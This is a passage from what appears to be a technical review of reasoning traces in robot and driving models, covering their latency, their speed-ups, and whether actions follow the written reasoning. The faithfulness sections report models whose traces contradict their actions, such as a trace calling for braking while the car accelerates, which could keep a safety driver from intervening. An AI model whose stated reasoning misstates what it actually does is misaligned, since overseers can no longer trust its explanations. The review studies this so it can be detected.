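Suppose a planner writes 180 tokens once per errand, which is about the length of MindPower's chain for Alice's apple. Suppose also that it writes 50 tokens a second. This speed is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. The planner then needs

$$\frac{180}{50} = 3.6 \text{ seconds}$$

If fetching the apple takes a minute, the trace makes the errand 6% longer.

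Now suppose a motor controller has to write the same 180 tokens before every call, and each call produces one second of movement. The minute of movement requires 60 calls, and the arm waits for a total of 216 seconds. The errand takes about four and a half minutes, and the robot stands still for most of that time.

The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds, without the fixed work in each call. The last row is the limit set by the Thor's memory, and a real model would be slower.

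| Writing speed | One trace of 180 tokens | 60 traces |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second (assumed) | 3.6 s | 216 s |
| Llama 2 on an H100, 9.6 ms per token | 1.7 s | 104 s |
| The same, further optimised, 5.7 ms per token | 1.0 s | 62 s |
| A model with 7 billion parameters on a Jetson Thor, at best | 9.3 s | 560 s |

Even in the fastest case, writing the trace takes slightly longer than the movement that follows it. If the arm kept moving while the model wrote the next trace, the pauses would nearly disappear. But each new chunk of actions would be based on a camera image more than a second old. That is fine when the arm is reaching for an apple on a table, but dangerous near a child, who may have moved since the image was taken.

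The planner can also run into trouble if the situation changes quickly. In 3.6 seconds, Alice could open the refrigerator herself.

### Latency, computation and context

If a model writes its action before its explanation, the action is ready after $T_d\,\tau$, but the model still generates $T_r + T_d$ tokens. As Lin and colleagues point out, the complete output takes equally long in either order. Stopping after the action is the only way to save the remaining computation, and it leaves no explanation to read.

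Lu and colleagues measured this delay in counting tasks, where the model has to write down each subtask because later calls use the list as memory. Their method has the model write while the arm carries out its actions, which takes 800 ms. The action is then ready after 127 ms instead of 220 ms. The model still spends 93 ms generating the text, which keeps the processor busy and would delay the next call if it took longer than the movement.

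Energy use probably depends more on the amount of computation than on latency. The processor rereads the weights for every token, whether the arm is waiting or moving, so a robot that explains itself after each movement may respond quickly and still drain its battery. Timings alone aren't enough to calculate the energy used, because power consumption differs between processors and between the stages of a call.

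Reasoning traces also lengthen the prompt if the model keeps them as memory, and every later call has to process them again. Discarding each trace after acting avoids this. Sixty traces of 180 tokens would add 10,800 tokens to a prompt that started with 291. OpenVLA is built on Llama 2, which accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so it would run out of room after 21 calls, even if it wrote every trace while the arm was moving.

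## What the written trace reveals and whether the action follows it

Waiting for a trace makes sense only if the text improves the action or helps the person who reads it. A reader can use the trace to find the step where a decision went wrong, correct that step in words while the robot is still working, or investigate a failure afterwards. All of these uses assume that the text is connected to the robot's movement, and a reader can't confirm that from the text alone.

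### Finding and correcting a mistake

In one trial that Zawalski and colleagues describe, the arm failed to pick up a screwdriver. The trace showed that the model had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver, so the arm reached for the hammer. Someone watching the arm without the trace couldn't have told whether the model had confused the two tools or had aimed at the right one and missed. The difference matters because fixing the first problem takes more pictures of tools, and fixing the second takes better motor control.

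Zawalski and colleagues also tested whether people could fix such mistakes by talking to the robot. They chose some of their hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup and picking up an object that isn't yellow. The policy succeeded 32% of the time without help. They then repeated the trials with a human operator, who could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the rewritten trace for five steps.

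Correction raised the policy's success rate by 48%. Zawalski and colleagues usually report such gains in percentage points, so the corrected policy probably succeeded about 80% of the time. They also gave OpenVLA and RT-2-X one correction per attempt. Those models write no trace, so ChatGPT added the correction to the instruction instead, and neither model improved as much.

The experiment shows that changing the text can change what the arm does. It is weaker evidence of how well people can diagnose a fault from a trace, because an operator who had only watched the arm go to the wrong corner could have made the same remark. The operator also supplied facts the model had got wrong, and had to be watching at the right moment.

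After an accident, an investigator may have only the robot's log. A false line in that log may not have caused the failure, since MindPower's model sometimes acted correctly despite an early mistake. If the investigator also has the camera image and the model, correcting the suspicious line and rerunning the model is a better test than reading the log. If the robot still takes the same action, the false line probably didn't cause it.

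### Four properties of a trace

A trace can be good in several ways, and each needs a different test.

| Property | Example with a robot arm | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The model writes "move down, since the cup is below the arm", which anyone looking at the table can understand | Ask people to read it |
| Improves performance | The arm puts the edible object in the bowl more often when the model writes a trace | Compare success with and without the trace |
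| Agrees with the action | The model writes "down" and the arm moves down | Compare the text with the movement |
| Faithful | The arm moves down because the model located the cup below it, and not because arms in the training data usually moved down at this stage | Change the text or the scene and see whether the action changes accordingly |

A trace can have any of the first three properties without being faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the difference between reasoning that improves a decision and reasoning that reflects how the model reached it. In its example, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that the dashed line allows a lane change, and the car changes lanes. If those considerations determined the manoeuvre, the car should drive straight on once someone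 removes the tree from the image, and if it still changes lanes, something else determined the manoeuvre.

### Does the car do what the model wrote?

Foutter and colleagues first examined Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from NVIDIA. They compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with a later version also trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator looked at the camera image and both traces, and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded which version's path was closer to the one the real car took.

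If better reasoning caused the better driving, the two should improve together, but they did so only loosely. The later version's sideways error fell most reliably in scenes where its trace was also better. But its path also tended to be better in scenes where both traces were equally unrelated to what the camera showed, and in some where the annotator preferred the older trace. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes split into six groups. A model can apparently learn to drive better without learning to explain better, though its text may still influence the path.

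They then trained their own driving model to write a trace with fixed parts. The model describes the scene, justifies the next move, and picks two labels, one for speed (such as "yield") and one for steering (such as "lane keeping"). It then outputs 24 points for the car to pass through over the next six seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked five links between these parts in about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, though the models had trained only on American scenes.

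The table shows the percentage of traces that passed each check. The first column is followed by versions trained with additional reinforcement learning, and these versions differ in what the reward measured.

| What has to match | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for path accuracy | Reward for matching a reference trace | Reward for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description and camera image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
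| Justification and scene | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Labels and justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path and labels | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path and justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

The labels nearly always match the justification, so the text is internally consistent. But even in the most consistent version, the planned path contradicts the justification in nearly three cases out of ten. A person who checks only whether the explanation makes sense would miss most of these contradictions.

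The last column comes from a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Foutter and colleagues trained it on 40,000 traces that Gemini had labelled. They had spoiled half of these on purpose, for example by swapping in the justification from a different scene. During reinforcement learning, the driving model received the reward

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log P_e + r_{\text{format}}$$

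ADE is the average distance between the planned and the recorded path, $P_e$ is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to link $e$ being consistent, and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the right layout. Because of the logarithm, a single bad link carries a large penalty. A link with $P_e = 0.9$ adds 0.1 to the penalty, and one with $P_e = 0.01$ adds 4.6. Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, this reward raised the share of fully consistent traces by 18 points and increased the path error by about 15 centimetres.

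Some of that gain may reflect Gemini's particular judgement, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the result. In a pilot with 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The annotators themselves split two against two in ten of the 100 cases on whether the scene description matched the image. The consistency reward also leads the reference-trace reward by only four points in Germany and about two on American roads.

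Another of their rewards favoured traces that made the model more confident in the path it had chosen. Only 25.0% of the resulting traces passed all five checks, a smaller share than before reinforcement learning. A trace can help a model predict its own path without describing that path in a way an outside reader would recognise.

### Rare hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, where the model can't rely on familiar patterns. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add one hazard to each camera image, such as a fire on the road, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle driving on the wrong side. They then ran each model on the original and edited scenes. Gemini judged whether the text identified the hazard and stated a sensible response, whether the path changed sensibly, and whether the text matched the path change.

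The paper reports percentages, but the numbers are small enough that counts are easier to interpret:

| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Text and path fit together and fit the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for consistency | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Reward for matching a reference trace | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Reward for path accuracy | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

According to the abstract, training for faithfulness made the model 1.6 times as responsive as a leading driving model. That ratio comes from five scenes versus three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every model failed the combined test in more than nine out of ten scenes. None of them was trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the scores as a rough indication.

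The first two columns show that the consistency-trained model changed its path sensibly in 21 scenes but described the hazard properly in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted to something that the text had missed or described poorly. Information from the image probably influenced the path without passing through the text.

Mismatches are more dangerous when the trace is more cautious than the action. In a scene with an added cyclist, the model trained for path accuracy generated a trace that called for slowing down, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo generated a trace that described yielding, but it steered without braking. A safety driver who read either trace would have been less likely to intervene.

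### Checking the movement against the plan

Robot arms have the same problem. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of $\pi_0$ to write its plan, what it has already done and what it has to do next. On ten familiar tasks in the LIBERO simulator, the written plans were always correct, and most failures occurred because the arm's movements didn't follow them. In one example, the written next step was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

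Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness. In the above table's terms, it is a lack of agreement, because they compare the plan with the outcome and don't examine how the model produced the movement.

Their remedy is to check the outcome before the robot moves, without retraining the model:

1. The model writes the next step, such as picking up the soup.
2. It generates ten candidate movements, which differ because the action expert starts from random noise.
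3. Each candidate runs in its own copy of the simulator until the model would next stop to write.
4. GPT-4o receives an image from the start of the task, the predicted final image and the written step, and judges whether the step has succeeded.
5. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes, without waiting for the others.

With this check, the policy succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks. The gains were larger when the robot had to recombine skills, reaching up to 15 percentage points over the best alternative. For example, a model that had learned to put the soup and the butter in a basket in one task, and the cream cheese in another, might then have to put in the soup and the cream cheese. When Wu and colleagues changed the background and the camera position, success fell to 45%, still over 17 points ahead of the next-best method.

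These results come from conditions that suit the check unusually well. The copies of the simulator predict each outcome almost perfectly because they run the same physics as the test. In a real kitchen, the robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital replica, and either would sometimes be wrong about whether the can slips. GPT-4o also makes mistakes when the gripper hides an object or when success depends on fine contact. The check can only choose among the ten candidates, so the robot fails if none of them picks up the soup.

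The check also doesn't test whether the plan fits the user's request. If the user asked for soup and the model planned to fetch butter, GPT-4o would approve the movement that fetches the butter. But the check does let the plan influence what the robot does, since a different plan would lead GPT-4o to accept a different movement. A person who reads the plan therefore has more reason to expect the robot to follow it, even though the model still generates its candidate movements as before.

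### Replacing the trace

A trace can agree with every action and still play no part in choosing them. The model might compute the path from the camera image and write a matching account alongside. Foutter and colleagues therefore describe consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their strict definition asks what happens when someone overwrites a step of the trace:

$$p(a \mid do(z_k = z'_k),\, o,\, z_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K}\left[\,p(a \mid z_K)\,\right]$$

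Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is the camera image, and $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the steps of the trace. $do(z_k = z'_k)$ means that someone replaces step $k$ by hand. On the right-hand side, the model writes the remaining steps from the replaced one, and the action depends only on the last of them. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the image shows.

No useful driving model could meet this standard completely. The words "turn right" don't specify the shape of the bend, so the model also needs visual input from the road to place its 24 points. The trace may still give the real reason for the turn. It is more practical to measure how much of the action changes when the text changes.

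Lin and colleagues tested whether the action follows the trace in a driving model that writes a trace before acting. After the model wrote its trace, they replaced it with different text and let the model continue to its answer. They kept the image, the instruction and the model's weights the same. In the navigation task, the model decides where a car in an underground car park should turn. In the path task, it outputs five points that lead a car on an open road to a target, such as a parked silver SUV.

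The false traces were of two kinds. One was a single text used for every scene in a task. The navigation version describes an exit sign pointing right and concludes "turn right", whatever the camera shows. The other was the trace the model had just written, with its directions inverted. In one example, the text still mentions a sign pointing left to the lift, but now concludes that the car should turn right.

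| Trace before the answer | Navigation F1 | Average path error | Error at the last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m | 3.17 m |
| Fixed and mismatched | 11.84% | 2.00 m | 3.48 m |
| The model's own, directions inverted | 16.80% | 1.88 m | 3.27 m |

F1 is a classification score that combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. The collapse of F1 in navigation shows that the model usually follows the direction in the text, even when the image contradicts it. When the directions are inverted, the model also ignores the evidence that remains in the trace, such as the sign pointing left.

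The second test shows that the model's decision depends on the stated conclusion. Lin and colleagues conclude from it that the model follows the reasoning and doesn't merely match words, but the test can't show that, because the words they inverted are the ones the answer repeats. A model that copied the last direction it had read would fail in the same way. It is still unclear whether the sign and the layout of the junction influenced the stated conclusion. To find out, one could change the sign in the text, delete the conclusion, and see which way the car turns.

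In the navigation task, the last line of the trace gives a reader a good idea of what the car will do. But a mistake in that line will also affect the steering, even if the camera image clearly contradicts it.

### Why the path barely changed

The same kind of interference hardly affected the path task, probably mainly because the text there contains much less of the answer. "Turn right" is nearly the whole navigation decision, whereas "steer right-forward toward the silver SUV" leaves the model to work out five pairs of coordinates from the image.

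Lin and colleagues also measured this dependence without inserting false text. They replaced the content of the trace with meaningless padding of the same length and calculated how much less probable the correct decision became:

$$c_r = \log p(d \mid v, p, r) - \log p(d \mid v, p, \tilde{r})$$

In this formula, $d$ is the correct decision, $v$ the image, $p$ the instruction, $r$ the trace and $\tilde{r}$ the padding. The average was 1.81 for navigation and 0.09 for the path. If these are natural logarithms, the trace made the correct turn about six times as likely, but the correct path only 9% more likely.

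Two features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast. Many path traces contain few words such as "left" and "right", so the inversion barely changed part of the test set. The two scores also penalise mistakes differently. A wrong turn counts as a complete failure, while a path that bends the wrong way still goes mostly forward and may be off by only a metre or two.

In one published example, the path to the silver SUV runs 11.7 metres forward and drifts 1.5 metres to the right. If the model had drifted equally far to the left, its five points would have been about 1.5 metres from the correct ones on average. Inverting the directions in the traces raised the average error over the whole test set by only 0.05 metres. Even allowing for straighter paths and traces without directions, the model can't have followed the inverted text very often.

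The influence of a trace also depends on training. Lin and colleagues trained another model with the trace first in half of the examples and the action first in the other half. When this model wrote its trace before the navigation decision, its F1 was 71.71%, almost the same as the earlier model's, but $c_r$ fell from 1.81 to 0.31. Someone comparing the two models' outputs would see the same format and about the same accuracy, and could not tell that the trace mattered much less in the second model.

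### Asking for the action early

Another way to test a trace is to cut it short. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made embodied chain-of-thought up to 7.5 times as fast, largely by reusing text, and checked whether this damaged the link between the trace and the action. To compute their action-faithfulness score, they force the model to output an action after each partial trace. In the mushroom task, this would mean requesting a movement after the rephrased instruction, after the plan, after the subtask, and so on. They report that the faster version's reasoning is about as faithful as the original's, or more so.

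Such a test can show where in the trace the action is settled. If the forced movement changes from "left" to "down" after the model writes that the cup is below the arm, that line probably influenced the decision. If the movement is already final after the rephrased instruction, the remaining 300 or so tokens made no visible difference to it. This would help anyone who wants to shorten the trace.

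The test gives little evidence of whether the text is true. A model could write that the cup is on the left, move left because of that text, and score well even though the cup is on the right. An early decision also doesn't prove that the later text is false, since the model may have used the cup's position before writing it down. Partial traces are also unfamiliar to a model that has only acted after complete ones, so some changes in the action may be reactions to unfamiliar input.

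Fast ECoT's traces are also harder to interpret because, unlike the original method, it generates all parts of the trace and the action in parallel, each drawing on the text from the previous time step. The model therefore chooses a movement using the previous trace, not the one that appears alongside it. This usually makes little difference, because most of the trace stays the same from one step to the next. But if someone moves the cup the robot is reaching for, the new trace may give the cup's new position while the arm is still heading for the old one. An investigator would have to compare the movement with the previous trace to see why.

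## Writing less text, or writing it less often

Embodied chain-of-thought makes the model write out the task, plan and subtask before every action, even when they haven't changed. While a robot arm carries a mushroom to a cup, for example, the task and plan stay the same and the subtask rarely changes. The earliest attempts to speed up the method therefore reused some of the text from earlier steps.

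### The first shortcuts

In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues tried two ways to speed up an embodied agent that writes out its reasoning. In one, the model wrote a new plan and subtask only every fifth step and received the old ones as input in between, which is faster than generating them again. In the other, two copies of the model ran side by side, which doubles the computation. One copy kept rewriting the high-level text, while the other used the latest version to write the remaining parts and choose the movement.

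| Method | Success | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace at every step | 63% | – |
| New plan and subtask every five steps | 72% | 24% |
| Two copies of the model | 65% | 40% |

Each method had only 25 trials, so the nine-point difference between the first two rows amounts to about two trials. The main comparison with OpenVLA also used the five-step version, so its 28-point gain came from a model that was already reusing some of its text.

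Freezing the bounding boxes as well made the model 30% to 50% faster, because the boxes take up so many tokens. Success over 106 trials was 60%, compared with 69% for the normal version. That gap could be due to chance, and the faster model had also learned to predict the gripper's next four positions, so the frozen boxes may not be the only cause. But they are an obvious possible cause, since a box is wrong as soon as its object moves.

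### How Fast ECoT works

Duan and colleagues measured how much of each part of the trace changed from one step to the next in 1,110 recorded episodes. On average, only 8.4% of the plan changed. The list of objects changed much more, partly because the model kept giving the same objects different names.

In the original method, the model writes part $i$ of the trace at step $t$ from the current image and instruction, $c^t$, and the parts it has just written:

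$$r_i^t \sim P(r_i \mid c^t,\, r_1^t, \dots, r_{i-1}^t)$$

Fast ECoT replaces those parts with the ones from the previous step:

$$r_i^t \sim P(r_i \mid c^t,\, r_1^{t-1}, \dots, r_{i-1}^{t-1})$$

No part now has to wait for another, so the model can write all of them and the action at the same time. Each pass reads the model's weights once and adds a token to every unfinished part, so the total time depends mostly on the longest part, the list of objects. That list can exceed 120 tokens, and the whole trace has about 350, so the speedup is at most roughly threefold.

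The parts of the reasoning differ a lot in length; the gripper's position, for example, may need fewer than 20 tokens. Simple batching would pad the short parts to the length of the longest. Fast ECoT uses continuous batching, so each part leaves the batch when it is finished and stops using the processor.

The model still writes every part at every step, which Duan and colleagues list as a limitation. "Reuse" here means using old text as context for new text, which saves time but no tokens.

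In this synchronous version, the robot also waits for the whole trace before it moves. An asynchronous version releases the action as soon as its seven or so tokens are ready, and the other parts finish in the background and update a stored trace. Neither version requires retraining. Duan and colleagues tested both on an RTX 4090, with 400 simulated trials and 180 real ones per method:

| Method | Time per step, simulation | Success, simulation | Time per step, real arm | Success, real arm |
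|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 5.0 s | 70.3% | 5.6 s | 64.0% |
| New high-level text every five steps | 3.5 s | 66.5% | 4.3 s | 47.8% |
| Original trace, weights stored at lower precision | 2.2 s | 75.3% | 2.4 s | 62.2% |
| Fast ECoT, synchronous | 2.2 s | 80.0% | 2.5 s | 63.3% |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 0.69 s | 77.5% | 0.72 s | 70.0% |

The advertised speed-up of 7.5 times is for the asynchronous version on the real arm. In simulation it was about 7.3 times as fast as the original. The synchronous version was only a little over twice as fast in either setting, and storing the weights at lower precision, a standard technique that does not change the trace, did just as well as the synchronous version.

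Success rates didn't fall overall. The gain in simulation is large enough to be real, and most of it came from long tasks, where success rose from 45% to 69%. The asynchronous version's six-point gain on the real arm could be luck. The five-step shortcut lowered success on the real arm by 16 points here, although it had looked harmless in 25 trials in 2024.

Even the fastest version makes only about 1.4 decisions a second, and its timing is uneven. The standard deviation on the real arm was 529 ms, compared with 384 ms for the original method, so some steps must take well over a second.

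The driving system FastDriveCoT uses the same idea. It writes the parts of a structured trace in parallel, according to *BLUE* (2026), which reviews efficient driving models.

### When a reused belief becomes false

Parallel writing works well as long as the scene hardly changes. To see what happens when it does, suppose a household robot wrote MindPower's kind of trace in this way, cut down here to four parts. The robot is walking to the refrigerator to get Alice's apple when David takes the apple out and puts it on the counter, in full view of the camera. Each part reads only what the parts above it contained in the previous pass:

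| Pass after the move | Perception | Belief about the apple | Decision | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | David puts it on the counter | In the refrigerator | Fetch it from the refrigerator | walk(fridge) |
| 2 | It is on the counter | On the counter | Fetch it from the refrigerator | walk(fridge) |
| 3 | It is on the counter | On the counter | Fetch it from the counter | walk(fridge) |
| 4 | It is on the counter | On the counter | Fetch it from the counter | walk(counter) |

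At 2.2 seconds per pass, the right command arrives almost nine seconds after the move. A model that wrote the parts in sequence would have produced it after five seconds, because it would have used the new perception to write the command in the same pass.

This is the worst case. Every part also receives the current image, so the model may notice the apple on the counter while writing the command and ignore the outdated belief. Errors are likely to last longer in parts that depend more on reasoning and less on the image, so beliefs and intentions are riskier to reuse than a gripper position. If David hides the apple in a drawer while the robot is looking elsewhere, the camera can't show where it went, so the sequential method fails too.

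A reader of the trace from pass 1 would find a perception that contradicts the belief below it. In an ordinary trace this would suggest faulty reasoning, but here it may only mean that the two parts are based on images taken at different times. Logging the time of the image behind each part would let an investigator tell which explanation is right.

The asynchronous version gains the most speed, but its text also has the weakest connection to the movement, because the model acts while some of the text is several actions old. Duan and colleagues think this is why its success rate on LIBERO-Object, where the layout of the objects varies, was 75%, compared with 83% for the synchronous version. Its score on their action-faithfulness test, in which the model has to give its action early, is also generally lower than the original method's.

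### Choosing when to reason

Fast ECoT writes a reasoning trace at every step, even when nothing has happened. Other systems first decide whether the situation requires reasoning.

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, make this decision once, before the robot's first movement, by estimating how familiar the task is. Their method leaves the VLA itself unchanged:

1. The VLA's vision-language model turns the camera image and the instruction into vectors. The method joins these and compresses them to 64 numbers, $z$.
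2. A statistical model describes where such vectors lie for tasks that the robot has completed, using three clusters with centres $\mu_k$ and spreads $\Sigma_k$. The complexity score is the distance to the nearest cluster, measured relative to its spread:

$$S(z) = \min_k \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)}$$

3. A small network converts the score into a choice between acting at once, thinking, and abstaining.
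4. If the choice is to think, the vision-language model describes the objects and their relations and suggests subgoals. The method adds this text to the instruction and computes the score again. The robot goes ahead only if the task now counts as familiar, and otherwise abstains.

In three published examples, a score of 29 led to acting, 37 to thinking and 41 to abstaining.

The network learned to act from attempts that had succeeded and to abstain from attempts that had failed. It had no real examples of tasks where thinking helps, so Izzo and colleagues made some by blending a vector from a success with one from a failure:

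$$z_{\text{think}} = \lambda z_{\text{success}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{failure}}, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(0.5,\, 0.5)$$

Under this distribution, values near 0 and 1 are the most likely. About 41% of the blends are at least 90% one ingredient, but all of them are labelled "think". The label therefore marks a task as somewhere between familiar and unfamiliar, and doesn't measure whether written reasoning would make the robot succeed.

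Izzo and colleagues tested the method in simulation with two VLAs, SmolVLA and $\pi_0$, on familiar tasks and on versions with changed objects, positions, wording, goals or surroundings. Adding up their results for all 1,440 episodes gives:

| Outcome | Without routing | With routing |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 637 | 708 |
| Failure | 803 | 50 |
| Robot abstained | – | 682 |

The method's main strength is that it abstains mostly when it would otherwise fail. Of the 682 abstentions, 641 prevented a failure and 41 were mistakes. On a real arm, 6 of 40 abstentions were mistakes.

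The evidence that the reasoning itself helps is weaker. In one set of 30 episodes, $\pi_0$ succeeded once without routing and seven times with it, but only three of the episodes it carried out with routing involved any reasoning. At least four of the seven successes came from the unchanged policy acting directly, so part of the improvement must be due to luck.

Routing delays the first action by 0.52 seconds if the robot acts without reasoning and by 1.6 seconds if it reasons first. After that, the robot runs at normal speed. Average task times still fell sharply, because the robot no longer spends two or three minutes on an attempt that is bound to fail. The comparison was with policies that never reason, so it doesn't show how much time the method saves over a robot that always reasons.

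The method makes its choice before the robot first moves, so it also can't react if a person interferes later. If David moves the apple after the robot has set off, for example, nothing triggers new reasoning.

### A model that decides as it goes

Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025), in *OneTwoVLA*, trained a version of $\pi_0$ that chooses at every call whether to reason or act. It first generates a special token that indicates the choice. If it reasons, it describes the scene, lists the plan, summarises what it has done and names the next step. If it acts, it produces an action chunk based on its latest reasoning text, however old that text is.

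The model learned from labelled demonstrations when to reason. Gemini 2.5 processed 32 frames from each demonstration and marked the moments just after a subtask was finished. Lin, Nai and colleagues also labelled recoveries from errors and exchanges with people. The correct token is "reason" at these moments until the model updates its outdated text, and "act" at all other times.

The model succeeded in 87% of 60 trials across three long tasks: cooking tomato and egg, preparing hotpot and mixing cocktails. That was 30 percentage points more than $\pi_0$ and 24 more than a system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned at fixed intervals and a separate policy moved the arm. The robot pauses for two to three seconds whenever it reasons, but it reasons so rarely that its total task time matched that of $\pi_0$.

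Some of the advantage probably comes from memory. $\pi_0$ sometimes lost track of its progress and picked up the beef again, whereas the new model has a written summary of what it has already done. A version of the same model that reasoned at every step would have shown the effect of reasoning selectively. The fixed-interval system is a poor substitute because it uses different models and is delayed by Gemini's slow responses. When a bottle of oil slipped from the gripper, that system detected the slip only after the arm had reached the pouring position.

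These experiments count recoveries but don't measure how often the model reasoned at the wrong moment. The model recovered from 8 of 10 errors and $\pi_0$ from 8 of 14, which is too few errors to show which recovers more reliably. In the training labels for the tomato-and-egg task, human annotators judged 81.5% of Gemini's reasoning intervals to be correct, so nearly one in five may have taught the model to reason at a bad time.

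Lin, Nai and colleagues concede that people chose by hand which moments need reasoning, and suggest reinforcement learning as a better approach. Some driving models already use it. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) compares the paths that a model plans with and without a trace, and rewards it for reasoning selectively. *STEER* (2026) also learns from such comparisons and needs no labels for how complex a scene is. Such comparisons come closer to the right criterion, because they measure whether the text improved the path. However, *AdaThinkDrive* reduces inference time by only 14% compared with a model that always reasons.

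### What an inspector has when there is no text

If OneTwoVLA's robot had an accident during a step without text, an investigator would have the last trace, the images the model received when it wrote that trace, and a record of its subsequent decision to act. A trace written twenty seconds before the accident would show what the model was trying to do, but not whether it detected a child who walked up ten seconds later. The lack of a newer trace wouldn't settle this, because the model could have detected the child and continued without writing anything.

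In *Act, Think or Abstain*, an episode that begins with immediate action produces no text. The log could still include the score and the three probabilities. In the published example of a familiar task, these were 61% for acting, 39% for thinking and 0.01% for abstaining. An investigator could tell from these numbers that the decision was fairly close, but not which object the robot was about to pick up.

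Selective systems also leave gaps in the trace when a situation looks routine. A robot that confidently mistakes a hammer for the screwdriver would not stop to reason, so the kind of mistake that Zawalski and colleagues could read from a trace might never appear in one. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which sometimes classifies a partly unfamiliar task as familiar.

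An investigator could load the saved image and have the model write a trace for it. The trace might be informative, but the robot didn't use it when it acted.

### Shorter traces

A trace can also stay in place before every decision and simply contain less. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary traces made their driving model slightly worse than one with no traces. Better traces reversed this:

| Trace before the decision | Navigation F1 | Average path error |
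|---|---|---|
| None | 73.49% | 1.82 m |
| Original | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Improved | 73.85% | 1.74 m |

The improved traces are about 42% shorter, at roughly 75 characters instead of 130. These counts don't fit the English examples in the paper, where the first sentence alone is longer than 130 characters, so they may refer to Chinese text. The proportion is still plausible, since the trace in the published example of a car looking for the exit shrinks from 101 words to 64.

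The original traces included an average of 4.2 irrelevant features of the scene, such as parked cars, and 85% of the traces had a general reminder to drive safely. The improved traces included an average of 0.3 irrelevant features and no such reminders. They kept everything relevant to the task, so a person reading them loses very little.

The improvement may have come from something other than length. A multimodal model produced the original traces by describing the scene and reasoning freely. The pipeline for the improved traces first arranged the important features on a map, then used fixed rules to derive the decision from it, and finally had the model put that logic into words. The new traces are therefore better reasoned as well as shorter. In the published example, the shorter trace also omits the line that states the decision to turn right. Earlier tests had shown that this model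 follows such a line even when the image contradicts it, so leaving it out may have helped.

The advantage over writing nothing is also small, at 0.36 points, or about 18 more correct decisions on about 5,000 test scenes. Even if the traces shrink from 130 tokens to 75, the model still has to write those 75 before the car can turn, which takes about 0.7 seconds at the speed of Llama 2 on an H100.

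### Charging for tokens, or capping them

The improved traces are short because people designed them that way. Reinforcement learning could instead push a model to be brief by deducting a small amount $\beta$ for each of the $T_r$ reasoning tokens:

$$R' = R - \beta\, T_r$$

If MindPower's reward included this term with $\beta = 0.001$, a 60-word belief layer would reduce the reward by about 0.05 more than a 20-word layer with the same content, which would discourage padding. But the penalty also risks removing any text that raises $R$ by less than the penalty subtracts. If $R$ measured only whether Alice got her apple, the reward would give the model little incentive to keep writing that she seems to be searching for it, although this is the line a person most needs to see. MindPower's reward would partly prevent this because it also depends on what the chain contains.

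A token budget limits the reasoning while the robot is running, so a developer could allow 500 tokens for planning an errand and 50 while an arm is moving. The model then has to learn to finish within the limit, and the order of the trace matters because the last parts may be cut off. In the mushroom format, the object locations come last, so a budget that ran out after the subtask would leave roughly the subtask-only reasoning, which did clearly worse than the full trace. Moving the bounding boxes to just after the plan, as Zawalski and colleagues did to freeze them, would keep them within a tighter limit.

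## Training on reasoning without making the action wait for it

Even a short trace delays the action if the model has to write it first. Another option is to train the model on reasoning text and then let the robot act without it. Whether that works depends on what the text contributes, and Lu and colleagues distinguish three uses. The text can be a training target, where learning to write it improves the model's internal representations. It can be a memory of what has already happened, which the model uses in later steps. It can also be an input to the current action, and only this use makes the robot wait.

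Recent methods keep different combinations of the three:

| Method | Training target | Memory for later steps | Input to the current action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embodied chain-of-thought | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasoning pre-training | Yes, before the model learns to act | No | No |
| Reasoning dropout | Yes | No | In some training examples only |
| Masked trace, most tasks | Yes | No | No |
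| Masked trace, tasks that need a record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decide-then-explain | Yes | No | No |

### Does the robot need to write the text?

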